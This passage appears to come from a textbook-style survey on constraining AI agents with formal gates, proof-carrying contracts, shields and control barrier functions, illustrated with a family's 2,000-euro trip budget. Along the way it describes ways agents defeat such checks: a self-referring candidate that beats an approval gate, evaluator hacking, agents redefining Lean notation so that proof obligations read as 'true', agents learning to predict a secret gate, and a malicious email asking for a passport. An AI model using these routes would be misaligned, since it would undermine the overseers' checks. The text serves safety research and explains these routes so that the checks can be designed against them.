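Agents add a further problem because they work in loops. Developers can make a language model stop after a fixed number of words, but an agent program may keep calling the model forever. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss a violation that builds up over many of them, such as overspending through five bookings of 500 euros each.

One remedy is a step counter that forces the agent into a final state. Another is to score the agent on its reward minus a penalty that grows with time, so that it eventually gains nothing by continuing. The score gives the agent an incentive to stop but doesn't force it to. Either way, the agent has limited time, so the family could end up with flights and no hotel.

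### A candidate that defeats the gate

Automated gates that approve updates face a similar difficulty. After the holiday, the trip agent proposes a new version of itself, and a gate has to decide whether the new version is better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Self-Improvement Problem* whether such a gate can always be right.

Let p be the current program and q the proposed one. The gate V always gives an answer, with V(p, q) = 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The true score of a program is deliberately simple:

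J(p) = 1 if p, run on the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

The candidate q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no gate that always returns a decision can be both sound and complete.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now construct a candidate q that, on the input 0, computes V(p, q) and then outputs 0 if the result is 1, and 1 if the result is 0. Kleene's recursion theorem again shows that such a self-referring program exists. For any computable way f of turning one program into another, there is some program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns a program e into the program "compute V(p, e) and output the opposite", and q is the program that behaves like its own transformed version.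 Because V always answers, q always halts, and there are two cases:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no improvement. The gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement. The gate is not complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. The construction works for any score that depends only on behaviour and can take two values, one better than the other. It also works for the spending limit, using a program that books the suite if the gate approves the program and books nothing otherwise.

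They see the candidate as a formal version of evaluator hacking, where an AI system learns to satisfy its test instead of doing the task. The comparison is somewhat loose, because a system that games a test usually exploits a flaw, such as a missing case, and a better test would catch the system. The candidate q defeats even a gate with no repairable flaw.

### Search, randomness and secrecy

Suppose a program only has to search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate. Suppose it can also read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a generator that puts a candidate q first and fills the rest of the list with copies of p. On the input 0, q runs the search program on this generator, outputs 0 if the search returns q, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement.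 If it returns a copy of p, that is not an improvement either. If it reports that it found nothing, q outputs 1, so the search has missed an improvement.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every candidate. If it stops on every sequence of flips, it can make only a limited number of flips for any given candidate, so there are finitely many sequences. A deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the first theorem rules out.

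Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to find, since a proposer who can't read the code can't write q directly. But q still exists, so a guarantee that covers all candidates is false. Moser and colleagues describe secrecy as a defence against a specific attacker. Secrecy has some practical value, because a bad candidate that nobody can find is unlikely to do harm. But an agent that sees which of its proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the gate, and a more capable agent will learn faster.

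The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a fixed program that always returns an answer. The theorems also do not show whether people would do any better.

### What a time limit restores

The result is different if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p halts on the input 0 within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the gate considers at most B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. The gate can then run everything and pick the first candidate that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, never returns a program that fails to raise J_T, and finds an improvement if there is one among the B proposals, as long as each proposal is generated within the step limit. They also formally prove in Lean both this theorem and the impossibility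 results for certification and search.

The self-referring candidate no longer causes trouble because it runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than T steps because it simulates each candidate for up to T steps.

The gate therefore needs more computing time than the programs it tests. That is acceptable for a small update but awkward for constraining a system with far more computing power than its overseers. A proof avoids the problem because its checker does not have to run the program.

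The guarantee also concerns only the measured score J_T. Moser and colleagues show how far it can drift from the true score, using a construction that works for any even number of tasks. With six tasks, suppose the gate counts the tasks that a program gets right within the time limit, while the true score counts all the tasks it gets right, however long they take. The original agent solves all six but is too slow on every one. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

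| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the measured score rises each time, from 0 to 3 overall. The true score falls from 6 to 3. No program in the example refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. A long enough limit would show that the original agent solved six tasks and the latest one only three.

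A test of the spending limit has the same weakness. A program can stay below 2,000 euros throughout a one-hour test and book the suite in the second hour.

### Sound gates and what they refuse

The theorems rule out only the combination of soundness and completeness, and a proof gate gives up completeness. Checking a finite proof takes finite time, so the gate always gives an answer, and it never accepts a false claim as long as the proof system is sound. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies such a gate to its own rewrites, and proof-carrying contracts apply one to single actions.

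Such a gate has to reject infinitely many safe programs. A computer could go through all possible proofs in order of length and list every program with a valid proof that it keeps the spending limit. If the list left out only finitely many safe programs, someone could add those by hand, and the list would then contain every safe program and no unsafe one. Anyone could then test a program by searching the list while simulating the program, because eventually either the program would appear on the list or the simulation would overspend. But no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, so the list must leave out infinitely many safe programs. Moser and colleagues conclude that a proof gate must also miss infinitely many improvements.

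The infinite number of safe programs without a proof is a poor measure of what we lose by requiring one, because anyone can turn one such program into infinitely many by adding pointless instructions. For the spending limit, we can lose almost nothing. Suppose a safe program without a proof has to pay through the booking program. If it would never have requested too much, it makes the same bookings as before, and we can now prove that it stays within the limit. Even the program with the Goldbach search becomes provably safe, because the booking program would refuse the suite if the search ever stopped.

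This works because the booking program can recognise a forbidden step before it happens. Nobody can do the same for improvement, because no single step that a gate could refuse makes an agent worse. The drawback therefore mainly affects upgrades. A family that insists on proof that next year's agent is better may have to turn down agents that really are better.

None of this lets a stronger optimizer bypass a sound gate. A more capable system can prove more of its good proposals, so the gate blocks fewer of them. Safety in this sense is attainable if developers accept losing some improvements, but they may be unwilling to. A developer who repeatedly sees promising upgrades blocked has a strong motive to relax the gate, particularly if competitors have none.

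### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Refusals can be frustrating in another way, because people may be able to see that the refused program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, study systems that answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
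- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

No checker can handle every program, always give an answer, and always be right about whether the program halts on every input. The same limit applies to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

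In the trip example, let A be an accurate system that always either answers or abstains, and spends no money itself. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own text. If A reports that G keeps the limit, G books the 5,000-euro suite. Otherwise, G stops without booking anything.

If A reported that G keeps the limit, G would overspend and the report would be false. An accurate A therefore never reports this, so G never books anything and is safe. A report that G breaks the limit would also be false, so A has to abstain. Because the family trust A, they can accept this argument as a proof that G is safe.

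The result is narrower than it sounds. The family's proof assumes that A is accurate, and another program that starts from the same assumption can solve the problem too, although, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, that program has its own version of G that defeats it. They don't claim that people reason better in general. Someone could write a similar program to defeat a particular person, by having it book the suite only if that person signs a statement that it won't. Their definition of human-level reasoning also requires a system to solve every problem that a person can solve, so a system could fail to meet it because of a few artificial cases and still outperform people at all ordinary work.

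The conflict remains under time limits. For any limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps. An accurate system has to abstain on this program unless the system itself runs for about T steps, but the people who trust the system have a short proof of the answer. They prove a similar result under a looser standard of accuracy, where a system's stated probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always halts, there is a program on which the system always abstains, even though the program provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

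The family might overrule A and run G anyway, and in this case they would be right. But the safety of their money would then depend on an argument they had checked themselves. A capable optimizer with something to gain could offer them an equally convincing but flawed argument for a different program.

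## Requiring a proof before every action

A checker can verify a proof without any information about the system that produced it. The stronger optimizer can therefore stay unverified, as long as each of its actions comes with a valid proof that the action satisfies the constraint. This design grew out of work in the 1990s on safely running other people's software.

### Proof-carrying code

Some programs run much faster inside an operating system's kernel, but faulty or hostile code there can overwrite anything in memory. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel publish a safety policy and that programs come with a formal proof that they obey it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out the method in more detail. The person or company that writes the code is the producer, the one that runs it is the consumer, and they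 divide the work like this:

1. The consumer publishes the policy, which lists the permitted operations and what must hold before each one.
2. The producer works out a *verification condition*, a logical statement about the code that guarantees, if it is true, that the code obeys the policy. The producer then proves this statement.
3. The consumer works out the verification condition again from the code that arrived, and a checker confirms that the proof establishes it.
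4. If the proof passes, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Both sides compute the condition mechanically, by working backwards through the program. If an instruction adds p to the committed total c, and c ≤ 2000 has to hold afterwards, then c + p ≤ 2000 has to hold before. This calculation can't handle loops on its own because they can repeat any number of times, so the producer also supplies an invariant for each loop. In Necula's main example, a hand-written machine-code function uses a loop to add up the integers in a list. The loop's invariant is that one register always holds a valid list and another an integer.

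The consumer has to trust only this simple procedure and the policy. A digital signature would show who wrote the code, but trusted authors make mistakes too. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the code received is safe.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the proof already contains the steps that are hard to find. Confirming that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors takes a search. Similarly, a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The producer has to find the steps, including any loop invariants, and may try many that don't work.

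Necula's method needs a proof about the whole program before the program runs. Nobody can supply one for the trip agent, which is a large neural network.

### A contract for one action at a time

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a proof about each action rather than about the agent. The agent can reason in any way and can use a separate program to write its proofs. Their gate, called the Airlock, runs the tools and holds whatever the contract protects, such as payment credentials or a passport.

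A contract has these main parts:

- A set of states. A state s records what the contract is about, such as the money committed, the hotels booked and who has received the passport.
- A constraint C. C(s) means that state s satisfies it.
- A list of tools. Each tool T has a routine that does the work and a transition model D_T. D_T(i, s, s′) means that if the agent calls the tool with input i in state s, the system may be in state s′ at some moment during the call.
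- A view. View(s) is the part of state s that the agent can see. In the travel contract, it leaves out the contents of the passport.

The transition model covers the beginning, middle and end of each call, including calls that fail or never return. It must also cover changes the tool didn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling a room. It may allow states that never occur in practice, which makes the gate stricter but not less safe.

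Before a call can run, the agent must prove a statement called the *obligation*. For tool T, input i and view v, it is

∀s: if View(s) = v and C(s), then [∃s′: D_T(i, s, s′)] and [∀s′: if D_T(i, s, s′), then C(s′)].

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The variable s covers every state in which the contract is in force. The conditions View(s) = v and C(s) limit these to the states the agent cannot rule out, given what it sees and that the contract has held so far. From every such state, the model must allow at least one state during the call, and every state it allows must satisfy the constraint.

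Requiring at least one state closes a loophole. Suppose the model of the booking tool covers only hotels that charge in euros, and the agent asks for a room in Zurich priced in Swiss francs. The model then allows no states, so it would be trivially true that every state it allows is within budget. Without the requirement, the agent could get approval for a call about which the model contains no information.

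### Bookings of 140 and 160 euros

Suppose the family's agent has committed 1,850 of the 2,000 euros and can see this total. Its booking tool takes as input a maximum charge of m euros, including fees. The tool records the full m as committed before sending any request to the payment provider, so the total is at most 1,850 + m throughout the call.

For a room capped at 140 euros, the total stays between 1,850 and 1,990, which is within the limit, and the proof is a line of arithmetic. For a room capped at 160 euros, under the model, the total could reach 2,010. The obligation is therefore false and the agent cannot prove it, even though the hotel might have charged only 145 euros. The agent can still try for the room by asking again with a cap of 150.

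A less informative view makes the gate stricter. If the agent could see only that the total was between 1,800 and 1,900 euros, it would have to prove that the booking was safe even if the total were 1,900. It could then book rooms capped at 100 euros but not the one at 140, even though the true total is 1,850.

The family could instead write a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros a night for the three nights. This keeps the total at 1,800 or less, but Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it also blocks a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which comes to 1,900. They prove that no safe rule based on the same view can allow a call whose obligation is false, because a rule is safe only if each call it allows is harmless from every state the agent cannot rule out, and the obligation is the claim that the call is harmless from all those states.

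To enforce the budget alone, though, the family doesn't need proofs. A program that compares m with the money left makes the same decisions, and the three-action booking program works much like this. Proofs become useful when no simple test can determine whether an action is safe, or when people want to combine constraints without writing and verifying a new rule for every combination.

The Airlock must form the obligation itself. If the agent wrote the statement as well as the proof, it could prove something true but irrelevant. A proof language may also let users redefine symbols, so an agent could redefine the obligation to mean "true". Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited notation changes this way in a system for submitting Lean proofs. Their remedy is to build the statement directly in the checker's internal language, which submitted notation cannot change.

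The paper illustrates the gate with an invented session in which the agent works for a travel agency. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 and this hotel has none. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the system keeps the recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and that call fails because the contract allows sending it only to the consulate. The Airlock only checks whether each action has a valid proof, so it never detects the commission or the malicious email.

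### While the agent is thinking

A state can change while the agent writes a proof, so the Airlock runs its own *control step* between the agent's calls. This step can wait, correct something or end the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a company whose agent runs jobs on rented computers, and the bill grows while the jobs run.

To put numbers on it, suppose the budget is 2,000 euros, the bill is 1,850, the jobs cost 10 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to five minutes. The condition "the bill is at most 2,000" is too weak, because at 1,990 euros nobody could stop the jobs in time. The contract needs a reserve:

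b + r × h ≤ 2000

where b is the bill, r the cost per minute and h the number of minutes that a shutdown may still take. Here the sum is 1,850 + 10 × 5 = 1,900. If the control step waits four minutes at a time, it can safely wait whenever b + r × (4 + h) ≤ 2000. It waits twice, which brings the bill to 1,930. Another wait would require 1,930 + 10 × 9 = 2,020, so it stops the jobs instead, and the final bill is at most 1,980.

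In each request, the agent states which view it relied on and how many control steps may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every state the system could be in by then. Suppose the agent saw the bill at 1,850 euros, allows for two control steps, and wants to start another job. We treat starting the job as instantaneous. The bill could reach 1,930 euros before the job starts. If the job raises the cost to 12 euros a minute, the worst case is 1,930 + 12 × 5 = 1,990, so the agent can prove the call is safe. If it raises the cost to 15 euros a minute, the worst case is 2,005 and the request fails, although starting the job immediately would have been safe.

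### Why the constraint holds at every moment

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout, using four assumptions:

- A1, sound checking. If the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
- A2, coverage. Whenever a tool or the control step runs in a situation that its model covers, every state the system can actually reach during the run is one that the model allows.
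- A3, initialization and control. The contract comes into force only in a state that satisfies C. From any state that satisfies C while the contract is in force, the control step's model covers the situation and allows only states that satisfy C.
- A4, execution integrity. The Airlock runs as designed. Calls and control steps follow each other without gaps, and the Airlock records the state after each one. A call runs only if the checker has accepted a proof of the obligation for that tool, input and view, no other call has run since that view, and no more control steps have passed than the request allowed.

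Theorem 1 is that, under A1 to A4, C holds at every instant from when the contract comes into force until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction on the operations, which are the agent's calls and the control steps.

When the contract takes effect, the state satisfies C by A3, since A2 ensures that the real starting state is one the model allows. Now suppose that C has held up to the start of an operation that begins in state s.

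If the operation is a control step, its model allows only states that satisfy C, by A3. Every state the system actually reaches is one of these, by A2, so C holds throughout the step.

If the operation is a call, then by A4 the checker has accepted a proof of its obligation, and by A1 the obligation is true. The view in the request came from an earlier state, which satisfied C because C has held so far. Only control steps have run since then, and no more than the request allowed, so s is one of the starting states the obligation covers. The model therefore allows only states that satisfy C during the call, and by A2 the system reaches only those states.

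In both cases C still holds when the operation ends, so it holds when the next one starts. If a call never returns, the same argument applies for as long as it runs.

When an action comes up, the agent must prove that it is safe before taking it. This divides up the main step of the induction from the first section, which required someone to prove in advance that every action the program might take was safe.

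### Why a smarter agent doesn't weaken the theorem

The four assumptions concern the checker (A1), the tools (A2), the control step (A3) and the Airlock (A4), not the agent's intelligence or motives. A more capable agent would submit different requests and better proofs, but the theorem covers every possible sequence of requests and proofs. The same holds for an agent that has harmful goals or follows instructions in a malicious email.

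Capability still affects how much the agent gets done. A weak agent may find too few proofs to book anything. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the constraint holds, so the family may still not get its trip.

The assumptions still have to be true. A1 is hard to satisfy because a very capable agent might find a bug in the checker that nobody else has noticed. If developers run several independent checkers and require all of them to accept the same statement, only one of them needs to be sound.

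A2 covers everything that can happen during a call, including anything the agent might do to the system by another route. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an assumption of isolation: the agent affects the protected system only through calls that the Airlock runs, and it cannot influence a call after submitting the input. If isolation holds, the agent is bound by what the first section calls inability, and anything that can happen during a call with the agent present could also have happened with it absent. Engineers can then justify the models once, and the justification holds for every agent.

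Theorem 1 is about the state, meaning the record the Airlock keeps. Extending it to the family's real money takes two more assumptions: fidelity (the record describes the world correctly) and adequacy (the constraint on the record is enough to protect what the family cares about).

### What Lean has checked and what nobody has tested

Ciliberto and colleagues have written their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, so a machine has checked that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The check doesn't show that the assumptions are true of any particular hotel service or computer.

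They have also not yet measured how well the design works in practice. An evaluation would have to test whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents can find the proofs before their requests expire, and whether the system does useful work at an acceptable cost. They add that it should count completed tasks as well as violations, since a gate that rejects everything never breaks a contract. Yao's result on short Lean tasks suggests that current models can handle routine proofs. But those tasks had complete specifications and no time limit, so they don't show how an agent would perform during a real booking. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract.

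### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous ones along the way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a *shield*, a program that blocks any action by an unverified agent that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Designers supply the rule and a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from them before learning starts.

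The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It finds the safe set, which contains every state from which a controller could avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield then allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in that set.

One example is a hot water tank that must not overflow or run dry. It holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds, so opening the valve could add 6 litres before it can close again. From 93 litres the level would reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The algorithm found this limit by solving a game with 602 states.

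A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement works even with an agent that has finished learning and doesn't know about the shield. But an agent trained this way may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always steps in. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

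Like the theorem about contracts, the guarantee holds regardless of how the agent learns or how well, provided the simplified model allows everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, given that model, their shield blocks no more than it has to.

Many later shields need the probabilities of different outcomes, which people rarely know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples and keeps a range for each probability instead of a single number. The shield uses the worst value in each range. It also tracks a "violation budget", which is how high a probability of breaking the rule is still acceptable.

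For example, suppose the remaining violation budget is 5 percent. An action has a chance of between 10 and 20 percent of leading to a state where the risk of a violation is 20 percent, and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. The worst case is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so the shield allows the action. If the chance of reaching the risky state could be as high as 30 percent, the worst case would be 6 percent, so the agent could take the action only some of the time and would have to choose safer ones otherwise.

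Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for the ranges it has learned, the shield allows all safe strategies and no unsafe ones. In their experiments, agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew, while agents using shields based on single estimates could violate the safety rule. But the method guarantees only that, with high confidence, the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit, which is weaker than the family's guarantee that violations never happen.

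This shield is also computed before use, but the computation starts from data. Software is making it more routine to compute shields. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model of a simple grid world, so users don't have to write one, and computes the shield once, before training.

A shield would work well for the trip budget. For every total from 0 to 2,000 euros, the algorithm would find that a booking is safe if its cap is no more than the money left, which is also what the obligation requires. The two methods differ when there are too many states to analyse in advance, or when no algorithm can decide which actions are safe. The agent in a proof-carrying contract needs a proof only for the action it has chosen.

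### Control barrier functions

Engineers who control cars, robots and aircraft have a similar method for quantities that change continuously. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give an overview of its theory and uses, which include keeping a walking robot on a series of stepping stones. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must then keep

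dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes over time and α is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. If h starts positive and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

Suppose the trip agent could spend money continuously. Let h be the amount left of its 2,000 euros. Spending u euros an hour reduces h at that rate, so the condition becomes u ≤ α × h. With α = 0.1 per hour and 1,850 euros spent, h is 150 and the agent may spend at most 15 euros an hour. If it tried to spend 40 an hour, a filter would reduce the rate to 15, the closest permitted value. Such a filter usually solves a small optimization problem many times a second to find the safe action closest to the one the main controller chose.

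The designer has to find h before the system operates and show that, in every safe state, some available action satisfies the condition. For a car approaching a wall, a suitable h would be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The distance alone would not work, because a fast car close to the wall cannot brake hard enough to avoid hitting it. A car moving at 20 metres a second that can slow down by 5 metres a second every second needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

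Control barrier functions have reached real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns their use on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

### Who has to look ahead

Shields and control barrier functions require someone to work out in advance which states a system can remain safe from indefinitely, not just which are safe at the moment. Ciliberto and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid much of this work. In their example of an autonomous car, it is easy to say that a crash is unsafe but much harder to identify every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering could lead to one. Their approach has people state what must remain true, and the agent proves that its chosen action keeps it true.

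Assumption A3 brings back part of the work of choosing h, because the control step has to preserve C from every state that satisfies it. If C were only "the car has not crashed", it would hold for a car 10 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres a second, and no control step could preserve it. Whoever writes the contract would have to add the braking distance to C, much as the company with rented computers had to add a reserve for shutting down its jobs.

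Designers who require a proof before every action still have less to do than the designer of a fixed rule, because they only need a condition from which one fallback, such as braking, always works. The agent has to prove that any other action is safe. The method is easiest to apply where doing nothing is a safe fallback, as with the family's budget, because an agent that stops booking commits no more money.

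## Whether the formal statement matches the world

The Airlock keeps the recorded total at or below 2,000 euros, whatever the trip agent submits. But the family care about their actual money, which the record only describes. To conclude that the limit holds for the money too, they need premise 3, that what holds in the model holds in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this premise for a much larger claim, that proofs can control AI systems far more intelligent than people.

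### The argument from impossibility

Their argument has four steps:

1. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible.
2. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
3. A powerful enough AI system may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. Guaranteed control therefore requires technology for which a safety proof exists, with secure hardware that checks the proofs.

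Tegmark and Omohundro compare this hardware to a law of physics. They say it could not run a program that lacks a proof, just as no one can build a perpetual motion machine. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics rule out the harm, which is a much stronger standard than persuading a judge.

Under one proposal, requiring safety proofs might stop terrorists from using AI to make and release a virus. The AI system that designs molecules would not output a design without a proof that the molecule is safe for people. Data centres would not run uncertified programs, and neither DNA synthesis machines nor the drones meant to spread the virus would operate without a proof of safety.

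Step 2 relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety claim has no proof, it must be false in at least one structure that satisfies the axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has a finite number of states, and conclude that if no proof exists, there is a real way to break the system.

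For a computer on its own, with axioms that describe every step it can take, this is right. Either some sequence of steps leads the booking program to a bad state, or a list of all the states it can reach is a proof that none does. (The list may be far too long for anyone to write down.)

But the hotel is not part of the computer. Suppose the axioms leave open whether a hotel can add a fee after the booking. Some structures that fit the axioms then contain a 20-euro fee and others contain none, so the claim that the family pay at most 2,000 euros has no proof. The real hotel may never charge fees, in which case the proof is missing only because the description is incomplete, and there is no weakness for anyone to find. Now suppose the axioms state that hotels never add fees. The claim may then have a proof, but a real hotel can still add a fee, so the proof protects the family only if the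 axioms are true.

The same condition applies to step 1, since "provably impossible" always means impossible given the axioms. Physicists trust the conservation of energy because of very many experiments, which no proof could replace. A particular chip in a particular DNA synthesis machine has no such experimental record.

Tegmark and Omohundro list much of what step 1 still needs as open problems. Engineers can describe any physical device approximately as a computation, but they need to bound the error in that approximation. Tamper detection would need a proof that it catches every physically possible attack. Sensors need guarantees too, because an attacker can alter the picture from a camera. They also mention a chip with a hidden capacitor, which a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would still be correct, but it wouldn't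 apply to the chip the factory made.

### Fidelity and adequacy

Ciliberto and colleagues state exactly what is needed to draw conclusions about the world from the record. Let w be the state of the world, including what the hotels have actually charged, and let s be the record. Then ρ(w, s) means that s is a true description of w. A true description may be cautious. For example, if a recorded total of 1,990 euros means "the family have been charged at most 1,990", it is still true when their charges come to 1,950.

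The two conditions are:

- Fidelity: if ρ(w, s) holds when an operation starts, and the world and the record reach w′ and s′ at any moment during it, then ρ(w′, s′) also holds.
- Adequacy: for every w and s, if ρ(w, s) and C(s), then Safe(w).

As before, C is the constraint on the record, and Safe is the protection the family want in the world. The record must also be true when the contract comes into force. Theorem 1 from the last section guarantees C(s) at every instant. If the record starts out true, fidelity guarantees ρ(w, s) at every instant by the same kind of induction. By adequacy, C(s) and ρ(w, s) together imply Safe(w).

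For the budget, let A be the amount the hotels have actually charged and R the recorded total. The argument comes down to two inequalities:

A ≤ R ≤ 2000

The Airlock enforces the second. The first is fidelity, and it depends on hotels and banks.

Suppose A and R are both 1,990 euros, and a hotel then adds a 20-euro cleaning fee that the booking service never reports. A rises to 2,010, but R stays at 1,990. The record still satisfies the constraint and every proof is still valid, so the Airlock carries on as normal, but the family have paid 10 euros too much.

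The family could pay through a provider that declines any charge above the cap for each booking. They would then depend on one provider instead of on every hotel. The hotel could still ask for the 20 euros in cash at the front desk. The record would still be true as a limit on card charges, so fidelity would hold, but adequacy would fail because limiting card charges doesn't limit what the trip costs.

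In the example, the same 20 euros can break either condition, depending on what the record is supposed to mean. A record with a weaker meaning is easier to keep true, but it protects less. Ciliberto and colleagues make a similar point about bookings. If the hotel cancels at four o'clock, "the hotel confirmed the room at three o'clock" is still true, but "the room is confirmed" is not. If a contract requires only the first statement, the family can still arrive and find they have no room.

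The agent can also cause fidelity to fail. If it could phone the hotel directly and order a better room, payable on departure, the charges would rise without the record changing. A more cautious model of the booking tool would not help, because the record would still be wrong. This is another reason the design isolates the agent.

Now suppose every record is true and the hotels charge no hidden fees, but the agent books three nights above a nightclub for 1,900 euros, with a flight home at four in the morning. The family have two small children and would never have agreed to this. If Safe covers only money, adequacy holds as defined and the mistake is in Safe, which leaves out most of what the family wanted from a holiday. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no proof can settle whether Safe expresses what people intend.

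A stronger optimizer makes this worse. The agency's agent earns commission, so it looks for the most profitable trip that satisfies the contract. It won't give up any commission to please the family unless the contract requires it, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to find a trip that meets the contract but that the family dislikes.

The travel contract uses an "expert", a particular AI model with a particular prompt, to judge requirements that no formula captures. The parties choose the expert when they sign and agree to treat its verdicts as the truth. A hotel needs a rating of at least 7 from this expert. Fidelity is then easy, because the record only has to state what the expert answered. Adequacy depends on whether a 7 means that the hotel suits a family, and an unsuitable hotel with flattering photographs may get an 8.

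### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues built a more general framework around the same gap, which they call guaranteed safe AI. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically what the system's outputs would do to the world. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, should allow too many possibilities instead of too few.
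- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computation increases. The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check its output.

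There are many ways to build each component, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judgements by a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
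| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
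| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

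They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The trip agent's proof gate has a level 9 verifier, and its spending limit is a level 3 specification. If experts wrote and audited a description of hotels and payment services, it would be a world model at about level 3.

A high level in one column can't make up for a low level in another. People can learn a great deal about a black-box simulator from a short, readable proof, but they still have to find out whether the world behaves the same way. The levels can also vary within one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest strict models for engineered parts such as sensors, and weaker ones for how the system interacts with society.

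They also explain how a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps. Then the probability that the real system stays safe is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

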